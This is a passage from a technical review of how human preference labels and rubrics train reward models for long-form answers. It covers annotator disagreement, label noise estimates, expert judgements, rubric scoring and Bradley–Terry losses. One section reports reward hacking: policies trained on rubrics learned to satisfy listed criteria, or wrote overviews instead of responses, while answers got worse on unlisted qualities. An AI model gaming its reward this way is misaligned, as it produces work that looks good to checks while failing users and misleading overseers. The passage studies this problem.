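A label can most clearly be wrong when an answer contains a mistake. At the reported rates, such mistakes contributed to disagreement on about 5% of all pairs in MultiPref and 6% in HelpSteer2. Still, Zhang and colleagues note that mistakes can be hard to spot and that two people who notice the same one may weigh it differently. The share of pairs with an undetected mistake must be higher, because pairs on which every annotator missed it don't count as diverging.

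Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models built on Llama 3, released in 2024, could distinguish contested pairs from uncontested ones. Ideally, a model would give two answers similar scores when people are split between them, but the score gaps were nearly as large on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed. The team measured how well the gaps separated the two kinds of pairs with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, even when trained on every individual label. Models that also predicted how much people's opinions would vary scored 0.55 to 0.65, and most of them predicted individual choices about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models.

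An LLM judge had the same problem, declaring a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. WildBench is a set of test prompts for chatbots, and its own judge always favoured the answer that complied when people might reasonably disagree about whether to comply. A model that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request lost in five of six cases.

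### Labels with no preference behind them

Annotators may also have no real preference and choose an answer because the task requires one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws this idea from research on opinion polls. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times.

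Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by likely cause:

- In 25 cases (57%), the content gave people no basis for a preference. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
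- In 14 cases (32%), people seemed to form a view on the spot, depending on what came to mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one day and evasive another.
- In four cases (9%), they had apparently misread or misunderstood the task.
- In one case (2%), the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled opinion.

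These percentages cover only scores that had already been found inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all PRISM scores are meaningless. Scores out of 100 can also vary more than choices between two answers, and most long-form explanations have more content to judge than a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

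Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict annotators will look more reliable than moderate ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

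Repeating questions to the same annotator can't reveal every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently for months. If clearer instructions could remove the disagreement, personalizing the reward model would be the wrong remedy.

### Where to draw the line between noise and disagreement

Researchers don't agree on which conflicts are errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats disagreement as legitimate only if annotators rank the answers in the same order. For example, one annotator may call two answers "good" and "normal" while another calls them "good" and "bad". The paper filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors. This rule is easy to apply, but it would reject the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied, in which people preferred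 different answers.

Experts can also disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes conflicting ratings of mental-health answers to differences in the experts' professional frameworks. Training such experts further in the same guidelines might make their labels match, but one of the approaches would then disappear from the data.

Requiring people to choose between two answers can also hide that they find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI answers as acceptable or not. The 107 prompts covered topics where cultural or regional background might affect people's views. Each prompt had three answers, which three people judged. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The team illustrates the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which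 can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. The result does show how much a single preferred answer leaves out, whatever people's reasons for accepting the others.

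### Are nearly half of SHP's labels wrong?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of suspect labels in five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Original label | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in one answer | 1.4% |
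| HelpSteer | Helpfulness score for one answer | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's score for one answer | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two answers | 39.0% |
| SHP | Choice between two answers, inferred from votes | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. It and SHP have far higher figures than the others, and they are the only two whose labels compare answers with each other. Pan and colleagues' method scores one answer at a time. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, they marked labels above the dataset's median as positive and the rest as negative. They don't explain in their appendix how they converted the choices in HH-RLHF and SHP. But they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so they probably marked each preferred answer as positive and each rejected one as negative.

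Splitting each pair into a good answer and a bad one creates apparent errors. The loser between two excellent explanations is labeled bad, and the winner between two poor ones is labeled good. A classifier that recognizes quality perfectly would contradict both labels, even though the annotators chose correctly each time.

An answer at the 70th percentile of quality beats a randomly chosen rival 70% of the time. A classifier that sees only this answer should call it good, but the answer will be labelled "bad" in the other 30% of comparisons. Averaged over all levels of quality, a perfect classifier would disagree with 25% of the labels even if annotators chose the better answer every time.

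Two answers to the same question are usually closer in quality than two random ones, which further raises the share of labels that a perfect classifier contradicts. If quality follows a bell curve and the correlation between the two answers' quality is 0.5, the classifier contradicts 33% of the labels. At a correlation of 0.8, it contradicts 40%, slightly more than the estimate for HH-RLHF. Cleanlab doesn't flag every contradiction, so this calculation can't reproduce its results exactly, but it shows that a figure near 39% could arise even if all the labels were right.

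The estimate for SHP also conflicts with the results on LFQA-HP-1M. If 48% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge could match only 52% of them. Jahan and colleagues drew about 70% of their test sample from SHP-2, which selects pairs in the same way as SHP, and GPT-4o matched 69% of the labels overall. If it matched 80% of those from the other sources, it must have matched about 65% of SHP-2's. At most 35% of SHP-2's labels would then be random errors, and probably fewer, since GPT-4o also makes mistakes. This limit doesn't cover errors from biases that voters share, because a judge with the same biases would match those labels.

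The low estimates may also be unreliable. An error rate of 3.6% in HelpSteer would mean that two annotators agreed on whether an answer was good about 93% of the time. The initial kappa of 0.465 in *HelpSteer2*, which used similar scores, makes that hard to believe. Cleanlab finds only mistakes that a classifier can recognize from the text, so it misses plausible false claims that neither the annotator nor the classifier detects.

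Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate to set how much data their training method, SelectiveRM, ignores. They tested the method on the three datasets with single-answer labels, where the estimates are low. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would discard 39% of the labels, many of which probably record a sensible choice between two good answers.

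## Which qualities of an answer decide the judgement

When people explain why they preferred an answer, they mention accuracy, completeness, clarity and brevity, among other qualities. The closest study of these reasons for long-form questions is by Xu and colleagues, who paid experts to write a paragraph explaining each choice.

### Judgements by experts in seven fields

Thirty-five people from Upwork took a paid trial, and thirteen passed it and wanted to continue. Each of the thirteen had at least a bachelor's degree in the field they would judge. The fields were biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, with 20 pairs of answers in each. In 75 of the 140 pairs, GPT-3 wrote one answer and the other was a popular answer from Reddit. In the other 65, both answers came from Reddit and one had more upvotes.

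The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, up to three times as long as a WebGPT comparison took. They earned $3.25 per question, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. Some pairs had two or three judges, and the study collected 260 judgements in total for $845.

Agreement between experts, measured by kappa, was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. The other three fields had only one expert each, so agreement could not be measured. With 20 pairs per field, the differences between fields may be due to chance. When two experts judged the same pair, they chose the same answer about 80% of the time, slightly more often than WebGPT's contractors did.

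Averaged over the seven fields, experts preferred the Reddit answer with more upvotes 62% of the time. This is only slightly better than chance, which is another reason to treat labels inferred from votes with caution. Experts also preferred GPT-3's answer to the popular human answer 62% of the time on average, ranging from 24% in history to 90% in economics and law.

The written reasons show how two careful people can choose different labels. One question asked how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once, and one answer compared sound to waves meeting in the ocean. A physics expert rejected this answer because ocean waves and sound waves are of different types, while another expert chose it because the same comparison made the idea easy to grasp.

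People can also agree on a label for different reasons. Two biology experts preferred the same explanation of how sperm cells come to carry an X or a Y chromosome. One thought both answers gave nearly identical information but the preferred one had a clearer example. The other thought it was more detailed and flowed better.

### Experts and paid contractors

Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of their experts' explanations with 50 comments by WebGPT's contractors, all on pairs with one human and one machine answer. They noted which of nine qualities each person mentioned and which ones decided the choice. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and contractors 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 contractors. Contractors more often based their choice on conciseness or on specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups,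 and equally common in each.

Someone without a biology degree may well struggle to notice what an answer about blood clots leaves out, and so judge it by what is visible on the page. But the two groups judged different questions and answers, and that may explain some of the contrast.

The forms also differed. The experts answered direct questions about factual errors, irrelevant information and parts of the question that an answer had missed, with quotations where possible. WebGPT's contractors could leave the comment box empty, and their comments averaged 46 words, compared with 174 for the experts. People who are asked about errors and write four times as much will mention errors more often. The difference in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but it could still come from the form. The difference in completeness, 12 against 6, could easily be due to chance in samples of 50.

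### Length as a cue

Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues compared this rule with two models they had trained on about 9,000 of WebGPT's comparisons. One was Longformer, a small model that scores each answer separately. The other was a version of GPT-3 that takes both answers as input and predicts which is better.

| Whose judgements | Pairs | Longer answer | Longformer | Trained GPT-3 |
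|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 129 | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 52% | 62% | 55% |
| WebGPT, two model answers | 1,923 | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| *Hurdles to Progress*, human against model | 419 | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| *Hurdles to Progress*, two model answers | 370 | 48% | 62% | 51% |

The three columns are indistinguishable on the experts' judgements, since the margin of error with 129 pairs is about eight points. *LFQA-E* reports that even GPT-4o and GPT-5 barely beat the rule on the expert labels.

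Experts valued completeness, and a longer answer has room for more causes and examples, so they may not have cared about length itself. WebGPT's contractors, who were more inclined to reward conciseness, chose the longer answer only 52% to 57% of the time. Across fields, the experts also tended to favour whichever source wrote longer answers. In economics and law, where they strongly favoured GPT-3, its answers had median lengths of 105 and 112 words, compared with 66 and 73 for the human answers collected in those fields. In history, where they favoured people, the human answers in these comparisons averaged 356 words and were far longer than the model's.

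A reward model trained on such labels can't distinguish these explanations either. If longer answers usually win because they are more complete, a model that learns to score answers by word count will predict most of the labels correctly but will also give high scores to padded answers.

### Is a single overall judgement meaningful?

Xu and colleagues conclude that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful. They argue that the qualities people care about can conflict, as completeness and conciseness do, and that there is no correct way to weigh them. Disagreement between experts therefore doesn't show that one of them failed. Xu and colleagues add that models trained on overall preferences predict those preferences badly, and they recommend judging qualities such as factuality and completeness separately.

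Their conclusion seems too strong. Two experts who agree 80% of the time share some standard, even if it is partly a matter of taste. The trained models' poor performance is also weak evidence for the conclusion, because the models were small and learned from contractors' choices, not experts'.

The evidence for separate judgements is better where a quality has a clear definition. QAFactEval, a program that checks an answer against source documents, matched WebGPT's factuality labels 69% of the time, but matched the overall preferences only 50% to 54% of the time. The higher agreement on factuality is unsurprising because WebGPT's contractors also judged it by comparing answers with sources, but it does mean that a program can reproduce this part of the judgement when it can't reproduce the whole.

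An overall judgement takes one click, and the annotator can count anything that matters, including faults that nobody thought to put on a list, such as an insensitive tone in an otherwise accurate, complete and clear answer about grief. With separate scores, someone still has to decide how much completeness matters relative to conciseness. The developer makes that decision by setting the same weights for every question, whereas an annotator giving an overall judgement can weigh them for the question at hand.

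### Marking errors by place and type

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements by having annotators mark the faulty passages in an answer and label each with a type of error. The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that need answers of several sentences because they are ambiguous. An example is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", when two people held the office. These questions are simpler than most on ELI5, and the annotators had Wikipedia passages to check each answer against.

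The errors fell into three groups:

- Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, recorded for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons.
- Facts that the passages contradict or don't support, recorded for each sentence.
- Missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole.

One model answered the question about Canada by saying that Arthur Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1926. Meighen served until 1921 and again for a few months in 1926. An annotator could mark the model's sentence as a factual error, while a preference label could show only that another answer was better.

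Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers, chosen from about 70 applicants, marked errors in answers to 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions. Each question took about six minutes and cost $1.65, while writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. For comparison, the same workers also stated overall preferences among four answers to each question, which again took about six minutes.

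Two workers agreed on 83% of sentence parts when judging irrelevance, 92% of sentences when judging facts, and 85% of answers when judging missing information. Because 75% of the answers were incomplete, the agreement on missing information corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.60. The kappa for irrelevance is about 0.66. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on overall preferences.

They trained a reward model for each group of errors. The first two models give each segment +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they do. The third gives the whole answer a score for completeness, and it learned from pairs. The researchers had asked workers to correct the answers as well, and they treated one answer as more complete than another if it covered more of what the corrected version contained. The total reward, before the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, is

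$$R = 0.3\sum_i r_{\text{relevance}}(i) + 0.5\sum_j r_{\text{facts}}(j) + 0.3\, r_{\text{completeness}}$$

where $i$ runs over the parts of sentences and $j$ over whole sentences. The policy receives each reward at the end of the segment that earned it, so training can tell a good sentence from a bad one in the same answer.

The weights can reward irrelevant text. If the policy adds a short sentence that is true but irrelevant, it loses 0.3 for irrelevance and gains 0.5 for accuracy, so the total rises by 0.2. At the weights above, answers became only about 5% longer than before training. But lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made them 46% longer, and removing the relevance model led the policy to copy large parts of the passages. Wu and colleagues reasonably present the weights as a way to suit different users, but their results also show how much a developer's choice of one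 weight can change the answers.

The same workers then compared the results on 200 test questions. The policy trained on marked errors gave a more complete answer than the policy trained on overall preferences in 19.5% of cases and a less complete one in 9.5%, with the rest ties. It also made fewer errors of the other two kinds. On overall quality, it won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5% (61 wins against 49), a difference that could be due to chance.

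The preference method may not have had a fair test. Four answers make six pairs, so the workers spent about one minute on each pair, a tenth of the time WebGPT's contractors took. All four answers came from the same small model, T5-large, and probably resembled one another. The preference reward model picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model on its own task. With better labels, the gap might have been smaller. Still, with separate reward models, the researchers got answers that were at least as good for the same annotation time, and they knew which kind of error each model was meant to reduce.

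### Criteria for each question

Fixed categories such as "missing information" don't specify what a particular answer must contain. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used a separate rubric for each question. An LLM judge checks each criterion separately, and the score is a weighted sum of the results.

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, is the best-known example. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench to Google's AI-written search summaries. About 85% of the criteria it used were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a set of 34 that many conversations share. About 30% of all the criteria it used described something the answer should avoid.

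Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, did the same for research reports on subjects from history to consumer advice. One person drafted a question and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. No language model took part. The result was 2,593 criteria for 101 questions. Each has a weight from −5 to 5, and the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

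where $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 but also commits a fault worth −4 scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 8, or 0.5.

Sharma and colleagues report that this work took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or about 28 hours per question. Contractors working at WebGPT's pace could have compared nearly 17,000 pairs of answers in the same total time. A rubric can be used to score any number of new answers to its question, whereas a preference label covers only two. But a reward model trained on 17,000 pairs can also score answers to questions that have no rubric.

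Most training projects therefore let language models write the criteria. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models a question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. One question was whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" might affect solubility. The reference answer was only that ethanol is the better solvent. The model made this a criterion labelled "essential". It also wrote one labelled "important" that required an explanation of how immulcifiers work, although the word doesn't exist and the questioner presumably meant emulsifiers. An answer that pointed out the mistake might lose marks.

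Other projects look for better material to build rubrics from. ResearchQA has 21,400 research questions in 75 fields, and many of its criteria come from survey articles by experts, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, then add missing criteria and delete shallow ones. A small model trained on these rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from the best competing generator.

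Whether models write criteria as well as people do seems to depend on the information they are given. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult answer pairs with expert criteria. They found that even leading models wrote considerably worse criteria than the experts in a test where the criteria had to come from the user's instructions alone. Gunjal's team found little difference between model-written and physician-written criteria when used in training, but the models that wrote the criteria had a reference answer.

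### Agreement on single criteria

Evidence from HealthBench suggests that breaking a judgement into small questions does not necessarily make people agree more. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians, who judged whether answers met the 34 shared criteria. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, lower than Xu and colleagues found for overall preferences in any field.

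The shared criteria are broad, such as whether the answer asks for missing context (30% disagreement) or expresses the right amount of uncertainty (19%). Physicians may agree more on specific criteria, such as whether an answer names a certain drug. But a criterion like "hedges appropriately" still requires an overall judgement, so splitting the evaluation into criteria doesn't help until they are concrete.

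LLM judges face the same difficulty. Researchers usually measure them with macro F1, which averages the scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common label doesn't dominate. Guessing each label as often as it occurs scores about 0.5, and perfect grading scores 1. HealthBench's grader reached 0.709 against physicians. In *ResearchRubrics*, three judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 against human graders when they could answer only yes or no. With "partly" as a third option, they scored 0.53 to 0.57, although some decline is expected with more labels.

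The wording of the criteria also matters. Adding a short example to each criterion raised agreement by one to four points. Agreement fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed their meaning and emphasis.

Longer reports can also score higher when judges use rubrics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate correlations between length and score, from 0.24 to 0.28, for two of the three research systems they tested. Longer reports may cover more criteria, or judges may be more generous to them. Separating these explanations would require reports that differ in length but contain the same information.

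### Rubrics compared with preference pairs

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations not used in training.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| LLM judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
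| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria alone added about eight points to the plain mark, as did a reference answer alone, and using both added twelve. The gap between the last two rows is too small to interpret, because what appears to be the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. The test also favours models trained on criteria, because HealthBench scores answers by criteria.

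None of these rewards came from a model trained on preference pairs, so the experiment can't show whether rubrics are better than pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes that comparison. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and scored two answers on every item. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one, and the resulting pairs were used for DPO training. In a second version, Skywork, a reward model that ranked near the top for predicting preferences, chose the preferred answer instead.

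| Test | Before training | Skywork reward model | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format, and checklists clearly improved the results. The last two use general requests and are closer to long-form questions. Skywork did slightly better on one and much better on the other. Adjusting AlpacaEval's scores for length reduces Skywork's lead from 8.6 points to 4.4, so about half of it came from longer answers. The title therefore overstates the results for open questions. Reward models trained on preferences were also better at predicting which answer people would choose, as they were trained to do.

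### When the list leaves something out

A policy trained on a rubric can learn to satisfy every item and neglect everything else. In early experiments for the checklist paper, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. The researchers added a general requirement to every checklist that the answer should address the request directly and suit its context.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the problem on a larger scale. It trained a model on medical rubrics, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they could not. The rubric criteria had been checked carefully, so the fault lay mainly in what they omitted, such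 as precision, relevance and brevity.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same in medical consultations. Training raised coverage of the rubric by five percentage points but lowered appropriateness, measured on criteria held back from training, by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

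These judges are language models, and people might choose differently. But the results support keeping an overall judgement alongside the separate ones, because it can show that a list of qualities is incomplete. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) uses an overall preference signal during training to find qualities that the rubric has missed and adds them to the reward. This method generally produced better answers to chat, science and medical questions than training on a single reward or simply adding several rewards together.

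## Training a reward model on preference pairs

Most reward models still learn from overall preferences, one pair at a time. Working through a single training step by hand shows how one wrong label can affect the scores of many answers.

### From a pair to a loss

Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT's reward model from the model they had trained on human demonstrations. It took as input the question, one answer and the passages the answer cited. The passages were necessary because annotators had judged each claim against them.

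A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. The scoring layer of a reward model, as Wang and colleagues describe it, uses the list for the last token of the answer, by which point the model has read everything. It multiplies each number in that list by a learned weight and adds up the results.

The model scores the two answers separately. Training then adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

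$$\text{loss} = -\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

For the two answers about baldness, the expert preferred A. If the model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7, the gap is −0.5, so the model predicts a 38% chance that A wins, and the loss is 0.97. The slope of the loss has a size of 0.62, the probability the model gave to B. If each score moves by half of that, A rises to 0.51 and B falls to 0.39. The predicted chance that A wins is then 53%, and the loss is 0.63.

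Training changes the two scores by changing the model's weights, so the scores of other answers change too. Answer B said that the science was unsettled, so after this update the model might give slightly lower scores to other answers that admit uncertainty.

The size of an update depends on how surprising the label is. If A's score were 3 higher than B's, the slope would be 0.05. If B's score were 3 higher, it would be 0.95, about 20 times as large. So when a model has correctly learned that one answer is much better, a mistaken label on that pair has far more effect than a correct one.

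### Ties and strength of preference

WebGPT's contractors could rate two answers as equally good. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each answer, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If the model scores one of the tied answers 2 points higher, the loss has a slope of 0.38 with respect to the score difference, and training pulls the scores together. Wang and colleagues instead dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. This avoids training on uncertain labels but leaves the model without examples of two answers that should get similar scores.

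Some datasets also record how strong a preference is. For forum votes, Rosset and colleagues required a larger score gap when the ratio of votes was larger. Wang and colleagues had annotators' own ratings of strength, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With $\Delta$ as the preferred answer's lead, they compared three losses:

- Regular: $-\log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta)$
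- Margin, which Meta had used for Llama 2: $-\log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta - m)$
- Scaled: $-m \log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta)$

| Model's prediction | Annotators' preference | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by 3 | Slight | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Right, by 1 | Strong | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Wrong, by 1 | Slight | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| Wrong, by 3 | Strong | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

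The margin loss is 2.13 both for a correct but overly cautious prediction and for a wrong prediction about a slight preference. The scaled loss is equivalent to including each "much better" pair three times. Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to labelling errors, since annotators are more likely to make mistakes when the difference is slight. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* support this, as people were much less consistent about slight preferences than strong ones.

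### Repeated answers and long texts

In SHP, one comment can appear in dozens of pairs. If these pairs were split between the training and test sets, a model could score well by memorizing which comments usually win. The Stanford team therefore kept all the pairs from a post together, with 90% of posts for training and 5% each for validation and testing. Nakano and colleagues went further and used separate questions for the demonstrations, the reward model and reinforcement learning, so the reward model never scored the policy on a question it had been trained on.

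Keeping all of a post's pairs in the same split doesn't remove near-duplicate questions. To find posts, the Stanford team started with the 1,000 most popular in each forum and searched for the 25 most similar to each. Different posts may therefore contain almost the same question, as happened in ELI5, and the test results may overstate how well a model would do on new topics.

Repeated comments also make it easy for a reward model to overfit by memorizing the training data. The Stanford team recommends few epochs (passes over the data), and WebGPT's reward models were trained for one. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley–Terry models overfitted after one epoch. But stopping after one isn't a general rule. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models with different settings, and eight of the 18 best were trained for two epochs.

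Long answers may also exceed the length a model can handle. The Stanford team couldn't get training to work on inputs of more than 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. It advises shortening the question as far as necessary but never the comments, and skipping the pair if it is still too long. The accuracy figures for SHP therefore leave out many of the longest answers. Two ELI5 answers of average length would fit within 512 tokens with some room for the question, but two average HelpSteer3 answers would not. By 2025, the limit for *Skywork-Reward-V2* was about 16,000 tokens, enough for most of its data.

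### What more data buys

Nakano and colleagues trained reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 0.4, though the effect of size was noisier. At these rates, labelling 3.4 times as many pairs would add about three points, the same gain as going from their smallest model to their largest, which was 230 times bigger.

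Doubling WebGPT's training set would take another 2,700 hours of annotators' time and raise the reward model's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. The gains also can't continue indefinitely, because disagreement between annotators limits even a perfect model's accuracy to between 73% and 84%.

Model size had a similar effect in results on forum votes. The Stanford team trained two versions of SteamSHP on SHP and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The version with 780 million parameters reached 72.0% accuracy on the test data, and the one with 3 billion reached 72.8%. That is also about 0.4 points per doubling of model size, although a difference this small could partly be chance.

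A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on SHP reached 72% to 73% accuracy overall, and between 65% and 80% on individual forums. Therefore, at most about 28% of the test labels can be random errors, a tighter limit than the 35% that GPT-4o's results implied for SHP-2.

Training on more pairs doesn't always improve a reward model. On cooking questions, the Stanford team trained on only the pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score, with at most five pairs per post. This made the model more accurate on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 and left it about as good on the rest. Because the team applied both limits at once, the improvement could come from clearer labels, less repetition or both.

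*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a similar result on a much larger scale. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the initial model, whereas adding pairs that passed its checks kept raising accuracy. A model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times as large. WebGPT's gain of 1.8 points per doubling came from trained contractors' labels, so it may not hold for pairs collected from the internet.

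### Comparisons or ratings

A reward model can also be a regression model trained on ratings of single answers. Training reduces the squared difference between its predicted rating and the annotators' score. Researchers had found it hard to compare regression with Bradley–Terry training because each existing dataset contained only one kind of label.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated the helpfulness of two answers on a five-point scale and then chose between them. The difference in ratings correlated strongly with the preference (0.90), but when two answers had the same rating, the combined preference labels still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparing answers can therefore reveal differences that a five-point scale misses.

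Wang and colleagues trained all their models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as correct.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression first, then Bradley–Terry with scaled loss | 93.7 |

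They conclude that the two approaches work about equally well if the Bradley–Terry loss takes the strength of preferences into account. The results support this, but not a finer ranking. A score near 92% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs has a margin of error of about one point, and the team used the same benchmark to choose among versions of each model. The approaches also used different amounts of data, since filtering had removed around 30% of the pairs, while the regression model apparently learned from all the ratings.

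The filters seemed to help. Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of the pairs because annotators disagreed widely and another 22% because the average preference was zero, which left 7,118. When they restored the pairs with wide disagreement, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotator's label instead of the three closest. But every RewardBench pair has an official winner, so the benchmark can't measure whether removing contested pairs makes a model worse on questions where people reasonably disagree.

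A regression model's scores stay close to the rating scale, so a developer can keep every answer that scores above, say, 3 out of 4. The best Bradley–Terry model, however, gave the RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be correct as wrong. Such scores are useful only for comparing answers to the same question.

### Random mistakes shrink the gaps

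Suppose careful annotators would prefer A to B with probability $p$, and each label then has a probability $e$ of being flipped by mistake. A label favours A if the annotator prefers A and makes no mistake, or prefers B and makes one:

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

The reward model learns the preference probability observed in the labels, which includes annotator errors. With an error rate of $e = 0.16$, estimated from annotator agreement in WebGPT, a true preference of 90% appears as 77%, and the score gap between the two answers falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

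| True preference for A | True gap | Observed preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 77% | 1.22 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 83% | 1.61 |

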